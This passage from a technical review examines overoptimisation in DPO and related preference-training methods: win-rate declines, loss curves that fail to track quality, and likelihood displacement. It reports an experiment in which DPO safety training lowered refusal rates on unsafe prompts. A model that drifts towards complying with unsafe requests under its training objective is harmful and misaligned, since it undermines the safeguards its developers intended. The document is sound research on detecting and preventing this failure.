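Rafailov and colleagues then checked how well Gao's formula for reinforcement learning, d(a − b log d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence, fits these win rates. Its root-mean-square error, a measure of the typical gap between the curve and the data, was about half that of a quadratic in the KL divergence and about the same as that of a quadratic in d.

A quadratic in the KL divergence has terms in d² and d⁴ but none in d, so it starts out flat when plotted against d. The two curves that fitted better can both rise steeply from the start. The comparison therefore supports the square root as the measure of distance but provides no evidence for the logarithm in the formula.

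Gao's law for best-of-n sampling, d(a − bd), is a quadratic in d. The offline data fit both this shape and that of the reinforcement learning law, so they do not show that DPO resembles reinforcement learning more closely than it resembles best-of-n sampling.

The two laws differ most beyond the peak. The gain returns to zero at twice the peak's distance under the quadratic law and at about 2.7 times that distance under the logarithmic law. If the peak lies at d = 4, a KL divergence of 16, the gain reaches zero at a divergence of 64 under the quadratic law and 118 under the logarithmic law. Researchers would need accurate scores for policies trained far past the peak to tell the two laws apart.

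Win rates, unlike gold scores, also flatten as they approach 100%. Under the Bradley–Terry model, an extra unit of reward raises a win rate of 50% to 73%, but raises one of 88% only to 95%. Some of the levelling-off near a high peak may therefore come from the scale. The scale cannot produce a decline if every response is getting better, because a higher reward always means a higher chance of winning.

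The constants a and b also no longer reflect the size of the reward model, as they did originally, because offline training has no separate reward model to vary. Instead, they summarise the joint effect of the policy, the loss and the dataset. The formula compactly describes the offline curves, but nobody can yet use it to predict the peak of a new run from the size of its dataset or model.

### Loss and accuracy during training

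In these runs, neither the loss nor the implicit-reward accuracy predicted the win rate among models of the same size. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, by Angelica Chen and colleagues, shows more directly that the loss can improve while quality falls. They trained a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters for one epoch of DPO on Anthropic's dialogues. At successive checkpoints, they collected 500 responses to training prompts, had GPT-4 judge them, and measured the loss on unseen comparisons. After the win rate began to fall, ranking accuracy kept rising and that loss kept decreasing, so a developer checking for overfitting would not have detected the decline.

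Chen and colleagues suspect that pushing the gap between preferred and rejected responses too far damages the writing ability that the model acquired in pre-training. They did not test this explanation directly, but they did vary the influence of the reference policy. They multiplied the reference policy's term in the DPO loss by a factor γ:

L(γ) = −E[ log σ( β ( log( π(y_w) / π(y_l) ) + γ log( π_ref(y_l) / π_ref(y_w) ) ) ) ]

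Setting γ = 1 gives DPO, and γ = 0 removes the reference policy. The experiment trained models at nine values of γ between 0 and 2. With a large γ, ranking accuracy and win rate rose together, but they again moved in opposite directions once the model's weights were far from their starting values. Distance here is the change in the weights, not the KL divergence, so the position of this turning point can't be compared with the peaks in the other experiments.

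The low ranking accuracy of Zephyr-7B is typical. On 1,000 pairs from each of several common preference datasets, other well-known chat models such as Llama 2 7B Chat and Gemma 7B IT also scored below 60%. To find out why, Chen and colleagues tracked 1,000 training pairs through five epochs of DPO on GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B, training each model three times.

In the Pythia run described in detail, the loss fell steadily but few rankings changed. When the loss on unseen pairs reached its minimum, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the training pairs that the reference policy had ranked wrongly. It had mostly widened the gap between the responses in pairs already ranked correctly. Ranking accuracy improved substantially only long after that minimum, when the model was already overfitting.

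A short calculation shows how the loss can fall so far without correcting a ranking. Let c be the log of the factor by which the reference policy favours the rejected response:

c = log( π_ref(y_l) / π_ref(y_w) )

The difference of log-ratios in the DPO loss is then

ρ = log( π(y_w) / π(y_l) ) + c

The policy ranks the pair correctly when the first term is at least zero, which means that ρ must be at least c. Since the loss on the pair is −log σ(βρ), the ranking is correct exactly when this loss is no higher than −log σ(βc). At the start of training ρ is zero and every pair has a loss of 0.69. With β = 0.1, the thresholds are as follows:

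| Factor by which the reference policy favours the rejected response | Loss at which the ranking becomes correct |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 |
| 10 | 0.58 |
| 1,000 | 0.41 |
| 1 million | 0.22 |
| 10²⁰ | 0.01 |

The last row is less extreme than it looks, because a response's probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. At an average of one nat per token, a preferred response that is 46 tokens longer than the rejected one is less likely by a factor of about 10²⁰. Chen and colleagues found that the pairs hardest to correct were much longer than the easy ones. Supervised training on the preferred responses beforehand helped little, because it gives the model no information about how the rejected responses compare.

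The result shows that much of the later improvement in the loss comes from greater confidence about pairs the model could already rank, which gives little reason to expect better responses. Poor ranking does not by itself show that a model writes poorly, however, and Chen and colleagues do not recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of quality.

The results also suggest that the Pythia model's win rate peaked first, the loss on unseen pairs was lowest later, and ranking accuracy made most of its gains later still. A developer who kept the checkpoint with the lowest loss on unseen pairs would have trained past the peak in win rate. This order comes from one model and one dataset, with GPT-4 as the judge.

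### Larger models and runs without a decline

Barla, Nevali and colleagues at EPFL observed the same problem in larger models. For *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026), they trained three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on UltraFeedback, a dataset of responses from several language models, rated by GPT-4. They measured each policy's win rate against its own starting point on AlpacaEval 2. Under DPO, the win rate rose for the first few epochs and then dropped considerably. The checkpoint with the best evaluation loss was again not the best policy available.

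These measurements are more precise than the earlier ones, with standard errors of about 1.5 percentage points for the best checkpoints of the methods compared. They also show that models of this size can overoptimise, which the milder decline of the largest Pythia model had left uncertain. However, these policies peaked after several epochs, whereas the Pythia policies under weak penalties peaked within a quarter of an epoch. The cause of this difference is unclear because the experiments differ in model, data and training settings. A number of epochs that is safe in one setting may therefore not be safe in another.

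The later peak helps explain why Zephyr-7B improved over three passes of DPO on comparisons from the same dataset. Like Zephyr, two of the three models that Barla and colleagues trained were versions of the open model Mistral-7B. Tunstall and colleagues may have stopped training Zephyr before the decline began.

The decline also occurs with SimPO, which has no reference policy. SimPO scores a response by its average log-probability per token and requires the preferred response to lead by a fixed margin. In *AlphaDPO*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared SimPO with their own variant, which adapts the margin to each pair. They scored four checkpoints of each method on AlpacaEval 2, using a win rate corrected for the judge's preference for long answers. The variant also lost quality as the KL divergence grew, though they describe its loss as relatively modest. Because of the length correction,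 a change in the judge's reaction to longer answers is unlikely to explain the decline.

Other runs show no decline. In *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3 8B Instruct with a version of DPO that adjusts β for each pair. They scored a checkpoint after every fifth of an epoch, and the divergence and the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose together. Quality therefore does not always fall within the first epoch. But they stopped after one epoch, when models of similar size in the EPFL experiments were still improving, so quality could have peaked later. The adaptive β may also have helped, so the result may not carry over to ordinary DPO. The EPFL team's own method combines several policies trained on separate parts of the data, and its win rate levelled off without falling once it included two or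 three policies.

A weak penalty is not always harmful either. In *Offline Preference Optimization via Maximum Marginal Likelihood Estimation* (2025), the best DPO result for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model was a length-corrected win rate of 64.5% against the starting model, at β = 0.01. The same β led to a large divergence and poor summaries in the simulated summarisation experiment. These results show why β alone cannot identify an overoptimised policy. They support few conclusions about the two models, because learning rate and training time also determine how far a policy moves at a given β. The same paper describes DPO as unstable with respect to β, and as reaching high win rates early in training only when β is carefully tuned.

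Most published comparisons of preference-training methods could not have revealed a decline in quality. Wu and colleagues, for example, tuned the settings of each method and reported its best performance. On Llama 3 8B Instruct, DPO raised the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 24.0% to 40.2%. Well-tuned offline training can therefore improve a model a great deal, but quality could still decline at other settings or after further training.

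The evidence still covers a narrow range of models and tasks. Rafailov and colleagues lacked the computing power to go beyond 6.9 billion parameters, and most of the later curves come from models with fewer than 10 billion, which are small by the standards of 2026. The tasks were summarisation and open-ended conversation, for which the only affordable judge was another model. None of the experiments used mathematics or programming tasks, where an automatic check of the answer could replace the judge and remove much of the doubt about the judge's preferences. Rafailov and colleagues write that overoptimisation has persisted in applications of direct alignment to image generation and control, but they give no measurements for either.

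## Why the training loss leaves unseen responses unconstrained

One explanation for these declines is that the policy affects the loss only through the relative probabilities it assigns to responses in the dataset. Many different policies therefore have the same loss, including some that mostly generate responses no rater has judged.

### Many policies with the same loss

A comparison affects the DPO loss only through ρ, the difference between the two responses' log-ratios. If a policy halves the probabilities of both responses and moves the freed probability to other responses, ρ does not change. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) points out that two policies can therefore make the same progress on the loss while redistributing probability in very different ways.

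Preference datasets contain only a tiny fraction of possible responses. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10²³⁵ possible texts of 50 tokens, while the 92,000 comparisons in the summarisation dataset involve at most 184,000 responses.

Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, turned this observation into a proof while developing a method for training simulated robots from preferences. Rafailov and colleagues adapted it to language models the following year. The proof represents the policy as a very long vector w, with one entry for every possible pair of a prompt and a response. Each entry is the log-ratio log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)). Each comparison becomes a vector q of the same length, with +1 at the preferred response, −1 at the rejected response and 0 everywhere else. The product q·w is then exactly ρ, and the total loss is

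L(w) = Σ f( β q·w )

with the sum over all comparisons. Stacking the vectors q gives a matrix Q, with one row per comparison and one column per possible response. If a vector u satisfies Qu = 0, it belongs to the null space of Q, and adding it to w changes no ρ and therefore no loss. With the logistic loss, this is an ordinary logistic regression that has far more unknowns than observations. Such a loss is convex but not strictly convex, so its lowest point can be a flat region instead of a single policy.

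A change to w must also leave probabilities that add up to one. Rafailov and colleagues prove that the loss has infinitely many minima that place weight on unseen responses if two conditions hold:

1. The null space contains a non-zero vector whose non-zero entries all belong to responses in the dataset.
2. Every prompt has at least one possible response that is not in the dataset.

The proof starts from a policy that minimises the loss. Adding a suitable u from the first condition lowers the total probability of the dataset's responses without changing the loss. The proof then assigns the missing probability to an unseen response. This does not change the loss either, because the column of Q for that response contains only zeros. Different multiples of u give infinitely many policies with the same minimal loss.

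The first condition is always met. Both responses in a comparison answer the same prompt, so a number added to the log-ratios of all the dataset's responses to that prompt cancels in every comparison. The second condition holds for almost any prompt. Rafailov and colleagues describe the first as harder to satisfy and give contradictory labels as one way to meet it. But these labels help because they can give the logistic loss a minimum at finite log-ratios, and the proof must start from such a minimum.

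This result is compatible with the proof that DPO and the two-stage procedure have the same best policy, because that policy is unique only if the data cover the possible responses. When Azar and colleagues prove that their own loss has a single minimum, they assume that the dataset's distribution covers exactly the responses that the reference policy can produce. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains that without such coverage, a policy can be optimal for the DPO loss if it agrees with the intended policy on the responses in the data, and the loss is flat over the responses that the data miss. Each of these policies is still the best policy for some reward function that fits the comparisons, but some of those reward functions give unseen responses very high rewards.

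### Two small cases

The simplest illustration has one prompt, three possible responses and a reference policy that gives each a probability of one third. The dataset contains two comparisons of y₁ and y₂ with opposite labels, and y₃ never appears. The average DPO loss is

½ log(1 + exp(−βρ)) + ½ log(1 + exp(βρ)), where ρ = log( π(y₁) / π(y₂) )

The loss reaches its minimum of log 2, about 0.69, when y₁ and y₂ are equally likely. The following policies show that this holds whether their probability is high or low.

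| π(y₁), π(y₂), π(y₃) | Average loss | KL divergence from the reference (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | 0.69 | 0 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.69 | 0.41 |
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| 0.01, 0.01, 0.98 | 0.69 | 0.99 |

Rafailov and colleagues also list the policy that always gives y₃. Strictly, ρ is undefined for this policy, because it would be the logarithm of 0/0, but a policy can get arbitrarily close to always giving y₃ without changing the loss.

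The KL-penalised objective does distinguish between these policies once every response has a reward. If all three rewards are equal, the best policy is the reference policy in the first row. The last row is best only if the reward of y₃ exceeds the others by β log 98, or about 4.6 at β = 1. The dataset contains no evidence for or against such a reward.

Unequal numbers of labels fix the ratio between y₁ and y₂ but not the share of y₃. Hejna and colleagues show that if c₁ labels favour y₁ and c₂ favour y₂, the loss is lowest when

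β log( π(y₁) / π(y₂) ) = log( c₁ / c₂ )

If three labels prefer y₁ and one prefers y₂, minimising the loss with β = 1 requires y₁ to be three times as likely as y₂. The policies (0.75, 0.25, 0) and (0.03, 0.01, 0.96) both satisfy this. Setting β to 0.5 changes the required ratio to nine to one, but y₃ can still have any probability below 100%.

The second case needs only one comparison. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, consider responses a, b and c with true rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0. The reference policy gives them probabilities of 45%, 45% and 10%, and the dataset records that a beat b. Since a and b start out equally likely, the DPO loss is

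log( 1 + ( π(b) / π(a) )^β )

The loss falls to zero when the policy gives b no probability and a some, regardless of how much it gives c. The reference policy has an average true reward of 0.675. A policy that always gives a averages 1, while one that splits its probability equally between a and c averages only 0.5. The loss is zero for both, although the second policy is worse than the reference.

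Raising β does not rule out the worse policy. Liu and colleagues observe that in DPO, β controls only the size of each training example's gradient, not its direction. This is one reason they add a separate term that trains the model to imitate good responses.

### Margins that grow without limit

In the second case, the loss keeps falling until b has disappeared entirely, even though a single label is weak evidence that b is worthless. Azar and colleagues analyse this behaviour in their paper on IPO. If raters always prefer y_w to y_l, the Bradley–Terry model can match them only with an infinite difference in reward. In the best policy for the KL-penalised objective, the odds of the two responses are

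π_opt(y_l) / π_opt(y_w) = ( π_ref(y_l) / π_ref(y_w) ) exp( −(r(y_w) − r(y_l)) / β )

When the difference is infinite, the right-hand side is zero for every finite β, so the policy never generates y_l, however strong the penalty for leaving the reference policy is meant to be.

Raters rarely all agree, but a small sample of them often does. Suppose that 80% of raters would prefer y_w. If the dataset contained enough labels to show this, the best gap would be finite, with βρ = log 4, or about 1.4. With three labels, there is a 51% chance that all of them favour y_w. With one label, the sample is always unanimous, and it favours the worse response 20% of the time.

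The value of β still affects how quickly the gap grows. The slope of the DPO loss with respect to ρ is −βσ(−βρ), whose magnitude shrinks as ρ increases but never reaches zero. At ρ = 10, the magnitude is 0.027 for β = 0.1 and 0.00005 for β = 1. A run of ordinary length with a large β may therefore stay close to the reference policy, even though the loss has no minimum there. This could explain why β matters so much in the experiments despite having no effect on the final solution in theory.

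To test the argument, Azar and colleagues trained a policy to choose among three responses, using three comparisons that ranked them consistently. They trained for 18,000 steps and repeated each run ten times. DPO converged on the top response at every strength of regularisation they tried, while IPO stayed close to the reference policy when regularisation was strong. Tang and colleagues used the same example to compare their six losses at β = 1. The logistic, exponential and Savage losses all drove the policy to the top response. The policy stayed closer to the reference under the hinge loss and the two squared losses.

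Under the squared loss, the gap stops growing at its target, ρ = 1/β, because a larger gap would increase the loss. If the reference policy gives two responses equal probability and one always wins, the final policy gives the winner a probability of σ(1/β). That is 52% at β = 10, 73% at β = 1 and nearly 100% at β = 0.1, whereas DPO ends at 100% in all three cases.

How far this applies to language models depends on whether a model can fit each comparison separately. Tang and colleagues argue that human preferences are almost never deterministic and that the logistic loss behaves reasonably well in practice. Similar pairs with opposite labels also push the same parameters in opposite directions, which can keep the gaps finite. But a model that can memorise its training pairs, as Zephyr-7B did, can keep widening the gaps. Azar and colleagues suggest that a separate reward model is safer because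 in practice it underfits the labels. Its reward differences then stay finite, and the KL penalty can still balance them.

However, a finite target does not determine the probabilities of unseen responses. In an appendix, Azar and colleagues give an example with three responses, one of which never appears in the dataset. Their squared loss fixes only the ratio between the other two, so it has infinitely many minima. IPO limits how far the policy separates the responses in a pair, but it leaves the unseen response's probability as unconstrained as DPO does.

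### The offline penalty and the KL divergence

DPO's derivation begins with a KL penalty, so one might expect the loss to discourage a policy from moving its probability to unseen responses. Tang and colleagues examined what remains of this penalty when training uses a fixed dataset. Near the reference policy, where ρ is small, they approximate the general loss by the first terms of its Taylor series:

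E[ f(βρ) ] ≈ f(0) + f′(0) β E[ρ] + ½ f″(0) β² E[ρ²]

Since f slopes downwards at zero, the term in ρ rewards a policy for favouring preferred responses. The term in ρ² penalises any change in the relative probability of the two responses, and so acts as regularisation. For the logistic loss, the approximation is

0.69 − βρ/2 + (βρ)²/8

The quadratic approximation to the logistic loss is lowest at βρ = 2, twice the target of the squared loss. Early in training, DPO therefore behaves like IPO with half the β, which is one reason it needs a larger β for the same level of regularisation. The approximation fails further from βρ = 0. At βρ = 4 it gives a loss of 0.69, the same as at βρ = 0, whereas the true logistic loss is 0.02.

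The average E[ρ²] in this penalty covers only pairs from the dataset. Tang and colleagues found that the KL divergence has the same gradient as the squared penalty, up to a constant factor, when the penalty's pairs are drawn from the current policy and treated as fixed during differentiation. The true KL penalty therefore acts on the responses the policy currently generates, including those that have only just become common, whereas the offline penalty keeps acting on the dataset's responses even if the policy no longer generates them.

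The difference can be large, as the case with contradictory labels shows. In every row of the table, y₁ and y₂ are equally likely, so ρ and the offline penalty are both zero. But in the last row, 98% of the policy's own responses are y₃. Pairs drawn from that policy often include y₃, and a penalty on those pairs would pull the policy back towards the reference.

Tang and colleagues also constructed an example in which minimising the offline penalty can leave the policy far from the reference policy. The reference policy is a probability distribution over a line with three peaks, and training can only shift the whole distribution left or right by some distance c. The KL divergence is zero only at c = 0. The offline penalty, which uses data from a different distribution with three peaks, has several local minima, some far from c = 0, and gradient descent could settle at one of these. Close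 to c = 0, though, the penalty and the KL divergence rise and fall together.

They found a similar pattern when they trained language models with 700 million parameters to write summaries. With a large β, the offline penalty and the KL divergence increased together. With a small β, the penalty grew quickly and the relationship became much looser. Even where the two were well correlated, the KL divergence ranged from about 0.3 to 30, while the penalty ranged from about 0.03 to 3. A small change in the penalty, which the loss controls, can therefore accompany a much larger change in the policy's distance from the reference. These results fit the earlier finding that the choice of loss made little difference to the KL divergence at small β, when the penalty gave little control over it.

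### Which solution training reaches

Training may not reach a bad minimum, even though such minima exist. A DPO run starts at the reference policy and moves in small steps, so the policy it reaches is not a random draw from all those with a low loss.

In simple settings, gradient descent finds a good solution even though the loss also permits bad ones. Suppose the policy has one adjustable number, or logit, for each response, and probabilities are proportional to the exponentials of these logits. A gradient step on the comparison between a and b raises the logit of a and lowers that of b by the same amount. The logit of c does not change. In the example of Liu and colleagues, once the logit of a has risen by 2 and that of b has fallen by 2, the policy gives a 95% of the time and c 3%. Further training brings a close to 100%. In the case with contradictory labels, the gradients of the two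 comparisons cancel at the start, so the policy stays at the reference.

However, the result depends on the starting probabilities. Suppose the reference policy gives a only 1%, b 50% and c 49%. When the logits have moved by 2, a has 12%, b has 11% and c has 78%. Most of the probability lost by b has gone to c because c was already likely. With the logistic loss, c's gain would be temporary, since longer training would eventually favour a, which overtakes c when the logits have moved by about 4. With the squared loss and β = 0.25, the target gap is finite (ρ = 4), so training would stop with c at 78%.

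*Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) reports a similar effect in a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct. The experiment sampled 500 responses from the model and used five correct ones as preferred responses and five incorrect ones as rejected responses. It left the model's most likely response out of the dataset. During DPO training, the preferred responses became more likely, but so did the omitted one. This shows that probability can move towards an unseen response in a real language model. Since the model already favoured that response, the result also suggests that which unseen response gains probability is far from random. With only ten training responses, the experiment is weak evidence about the size of the effect in ordinary runs.

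Unlike the simple policy above, language models also have no separate logit for each response. All responses share the same parameters, so a step that makes one response less likely also changes the probability of many others. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) reports that the combined probability of the preferred and rejected responses falls during DPO training, in which case other responses must gain probability.

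To see where the probability goes, Rafailov and colleagues built a tree environment with only 27 possible responses, few enough to track them all. The policy makes three choices in a row, each among three actions, much as a language model chooses one token after another. The policy was a recurrent neural network, which reads a sequence one step at a time and uses the same parameters at each step. They first trained it to imitate three sequences, then applied DPO, IPO or SLiC to a single comparison between two of those sequences, at β = 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5.

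All three methods moved a substantial share of the probability to sequences outside the comparison, and most of it went to a few of those sequences. The probability of the two compared sequences could fall sharply during training. In one DPO run at β = 0.1, the preferred sequence kept much of its probability, but three more runs with the same settings gave varied and noisy results. The trends were similar at all three values of β.

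If each sequence had its own logit, a single comparison would eventually bring the preferred sequence's probability close to 100%. That did not happen here, which suggests that the shared parameters moved probability to other sequences. The variation between runs is consistent with the loss not determining the solution, though an unstable optimiser could also contribute. Rafailov and colleagues used a single comparison to exaggerate the shortage of data. The environment also has no measure of quality, so the experiment shows probability moving towards unseen sequences but not a decline in performance. In a language model, this movement can be an improvement when the model generalises well, and Rafailov and colleagues accept that some of it may be necessary to reach the best policy.

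### Unseen tokens as implicit value estimates

Rafailov and colleagues offer a second account, based on individual tokens instead of whole responses. It draws on offline reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm learns from a fixed record of past actions. Such algorithms often use bootstrapping, which means they estimate an action's value from their own estimates of what could follow it. If those estimates include actions missing from the record, errors about those actions can spread to earlier steps.

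A policy trained with DPO can be read in the same way. Write h for the prompt and the text so far, and t for a possible next token. Let q(h, t) be the reward for adding t plus the value V of the longer text that results. The value of the current text is then

V(h) = β log Σ π_ref(t | h) exp( q(h, t) / β )

with the sum over the entire vocabulary, and the policy chooses each token with probability

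π(t | h) = π_ref(t | h) exp( (q(h, t) − V(h)) / β )

The dataset contains only one or two continuations of most texts, but DPO calculates the probability of each token in the dataset by normalising over all possible next tokens. It therefore uses values for unseen tokens, even though it never generates text during training.

The coefficient β determines how much influence an overestimated token has. Suppose the reference policy gives 90% to a token with a value of 0 and 10% to an unseen token whose true value is also 0 but which the model wrongly values at 1. The value of the text before them should be 0, but the formula gives the following results:

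| β | V(h) |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.16 |
| 0.1 | 0.77 |
| 0.01 | 0.98 |

With a large β, the result is close to the average under the reference policy, and the mistaken token has a weight of one tenth. With a small β, the result approaches the highest value of any token, so a single overestimate can dominate and the policy will usually choose that token. Rafailov and colleagues suggest that this could explain how an implicit reward can fit the comparisons well while the policy writes poor responses.

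The account shows how unseen tokens can affect training, but it does not establish that their values are wrong. For any policy, even one with no preference training, the equations hold under a suitable choice of token rewards. DPO also never computes V separately or adjusts one estimate to match another, as bootstrapping algorithms do, so errors need not spread in the same way. The account predicts that overoptimisation will be worse when β is small, which matches the experimental results. But a small β also lets the policy move further from the reference, so this match does not establish that bootstrapping is the cause.

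## When preferred responses lose probability

The DPO loss depends only on the difference between two log-ratios, so it can fall while the preferred response becomes less likely, as long as the rejected response's log-probability falls by more. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They define it as occurring when training reduces both the loss and the average log-probability of the dataset's preferred responses.

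*On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports a clear case, in which GPT-2 Medium, a small language model, was trained on 100 of Anthropic's comparisons for 1,000 epochs. The last column below gives the loss at β = 0.1 for a pair with each row's average values, taking the first row as the starting point.

| Epoch | Log-probability of preferred response | Log-probability of rejected response | Gap | DPO loss |
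|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −247.2 | −258.9 | 11.7 | 0.69 |
| 100 | −280.5 | −334.5 | 54.0 | 0.014 |
| 1,000 | −308.3 | −436.9 | 128.6 | 0.000008 |

By the end, the loss is almost zero and the typical preferred response is less likely by a factor of more than 10²⁶. But a log-probability of −247 is already a probability of about 10⁻¹⁰⁷, so the model would practically never have written that exact text, before or after training. The fall affects users only if similar responses also become less likely and worse ones replace them. Overoptimisation requires a decline under the gold judgement, so displacement alone does not qualify.

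### Why some decline is expected

Before DPO begins, developers often fit the reference policy to the preferred responses by supervised training. Rafailov and colleagues repeat an argument from an earlier paper by some of the same team, which is that the preferred responses then resemble samples from the reference policy. Their average log-ratio is approximately

E[ log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) ] = −KL(π_ref ‖ π)

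where the average is over responses from the reference policy. The quantity on the right is the negative of the forward KL divergence. (The penalty in the training objective uses the reverse, KL(π ‖ π_ref).) Since a KL divergence is never negative, the average log-ratio starts at zero and falls when the policy moves in any direction, good or bad.

Suppose the reference policy gives a good answer half the time and a mediocre one otherwise, and training changes this to 90% and 10%. The average log-ratio under the reference policy is then ½ log 1.8 + ½ log 0.2, or −0.51, although the policy has improved.

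The argument applies only when the reference policy matches the distribution of preferred responses and there are enough of those responses to represent that distribution. A model that memorises a small dataset could make every preferred response in it more likely, so the argument does not show that the fall in the GPT-2 experiment was inevitable. Razin and colleagues also found displacement in models that had not gone through a supervised stage.

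To see whether the fall harms quality, Rafailov and colleagues plotted the GPT-4 win rate for their summarisation runs against the square root of the forward divergence, which they estimated from held-out preferred responses. As the preferred responses became less likely, the win rate first rose, then fell. The curves closely resembled those for the usual KL divergence. They conclude that falling likelihoods need not be a problem and are even necessary for improvement.

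The plot cannot show whether displacement causes the later decline, because both divergences grow as the policy moves away from the reference. In these runs, the likelihood of preferred responses is mainly another measure of that distance.

### Benign and catastrophic displacement

Razin and colleagues ask which responses gain the probability that the preferred ones lose. They call this displacement benign if those responses are about as good as the preferred ones, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

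To study this in the simplest setting, they used prompts that ask the model whether it agrees with a statement, with a single token as the answer. They first trained three models to give the preferred answer, then ran DPO on one randomly chosen prompt, repeating each experiment ten times with different prompts. The table gives the average probability of the preferred token before DPO and at its lowest point.

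| Model | Preferred and rejected tokens | Probability of preferred token | Notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes, No | 0.96 → 0.27 | Other forms of "Yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No, Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | "Yes", and another form of "No" |
| Gemma-2B | Yes, No | 0.99 → 0.77 | Other forms of "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No, Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | "yes", "Yeah", and other forms of "No" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes, No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Other forms of "Yes" |
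| Llama-3-8B | Sure, Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | "Maybe", "No", "Never", and other forms of "Sure" |

The size of a fall in probability is a poor guide to the harm it does. The largest fall, for "Yes" in Llama-3-8B, was harmless because the probability moved to "other forms" of the same answer, which differ only in capitalisation or a leading space. The smallest fall, in Gemma-2B, moved some probability to the opposite answer.

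The opposite answer gained when the two tokens in the pair had similar meanings, and the structure of a language model's output layer explains why. The model represents the text so far as a hidden vector h and has a vector W for each token in its vocabulary. A token's logit is the inner product of its own vector with h. For a pair of single tokens, the loss depends on h only through the difference between their logits, (W_w − W_l)·h. A gradient step therefore moves h in the direction W_w − W_l, and the logit of any token z changes in proportion to

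W_z · (W_w − W_l)

Suppose the vectors have only one dimension, with "Yes" at 2, "No" at −2 and "Never" at −3. Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves h in the direction −2 − (−3) = 1. A step of size one changes the three logits by 2, −2 and −3. If the tokens' probabilities were 10%, 85% and 5% before the step, they are 86%, 13% and 0.3% after it. "No" has gone from 17 times as likely as "Never" to 46 times, so the loss has fallen, but the model now usually answers "Yes".

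This example holds the token vectors fixed. In practice, training changes them too, which makes the preferred token more likely. Displacement therefore occurs only if the effect of the similarity outweighs this increase.

For longer responses, the similarity of the hidden vectors matters as well. Razin and colleagues summarise it in a centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

CHES = (Σ h_w) · (Σ h_l) − ‖Σ h_w‖²

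The sums run over the hidden vectors at each position in the preferred and rejected responses. The score is high when the rejected response's vectors overlap strongly with the preferred response's, relative to the preferred response's overlap with itself. The theory predicts that high-scoring pairs cause more displacement.

The team tested this by training models on sets of 512 pairs from different parts of the score's range. On UltraFeedback, the higher a set's score, the more displacement it caused. Training on high-scoring pairs made preferred responses much less likely, while training on low-scoring pairs made them more likely. Edit distance, a count of the changes needed to turn one text into the other, did not predict displacement.

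### Safety training that reduced refusals

Razin and colleagues then looked for the same effect in a realistic task. They wanted Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests more often. Each model wrote two responses to every unsafe prompt in SORRY-Bench, and a judge model classified each response as a refusal or not. If only one response was a refusal, the team labelled it as preferred. If both or neither were refusals, they used a reward model to choose. They trained each model with DPO on 85% of the prompts and kept the rest for testing.

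DPO lowered the refusal rate on the training prompts from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama. Refusals fell by similar amounts on the test prompts. The probability of the preferred responses had decreased along with the loss.

Both models already refused most requests, so more than 70% of the pairs were two refusals. Two refusals have much in common, like "No" and "Never", and training the models to prefer one over the other made refusals in general less likely. Choosing the preferred response in these pairs at random gave similar results, so the reward model's preferences were not the cause. Refusal rates also fell when the team trained only on pairs of refusals, or only on pairs with no refusals.

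Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores raised refusal rates. Adding a supervised loss on the preferred responses also prevented the drop, but it raised refusals less than filtering did. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked about as well as keeping 5%, but the refusal rate fell again when more were kept. Training on a separate human-labelled dataset, in which the responses were clearly different, caused neither displacement nor a loss of refusals.

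If refusing is the gold standard here, this is overoptimisation, and displacement is the likely cause. The filtering experiment supports that causal role, since the pairs whose removal helped were the ones the theory had identified as harmful. However, unsafe requests are an unusually sensitive test, because a model that does not refuse will often comply. In general conversation, any preferred response has many acceptable alternatives. Razin and colleagues suggest that displacement is often benign there, given how well direct preference training has worked in practice.

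### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, explain displacement by what happens when training lowers the probability of an already unlikely response. A gradient step that lowers one output's log-probability reduces its logit and raises the logit of every other output in proportion to that other output's current probability. The logit of the most likely output therefore rises the most.

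The following table shows one such step, with a step size of one, for four possible outputs.

| Output | Before | After lowering D | After lowering A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 89.0% | 74.3% |
| B | 15% | 8.7% | 19.8% |
| C | 4% | 2.1% | 4.7% |
| D | 1% | 0.2% | 1.1% |

When the step lowers D, A gains nine percentage points, although D had only one to lose. Most of the gain comes from B and C, which the step did not target. When the step lowers A instead, all the other outputs gain. Ren and Sutherland call the first pattern the squeezing effect. They prove for a simple classifier that the rejected output always loses probability and the most likely of the other outputs always gains.

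DPO also raises the preferred response, which can cancel the effect. If both responses are single tokens that follow the same text, raising one and lowering the other change every other logit by equal and opposite amounts. But once two longer responses diverge, their next tokens follow different texts, so no equal and opposite change cancels the effect of lowering a rejected token. Because the model's parameters are shared across texts, the effect then spreads to similar texts, including the preferred response.

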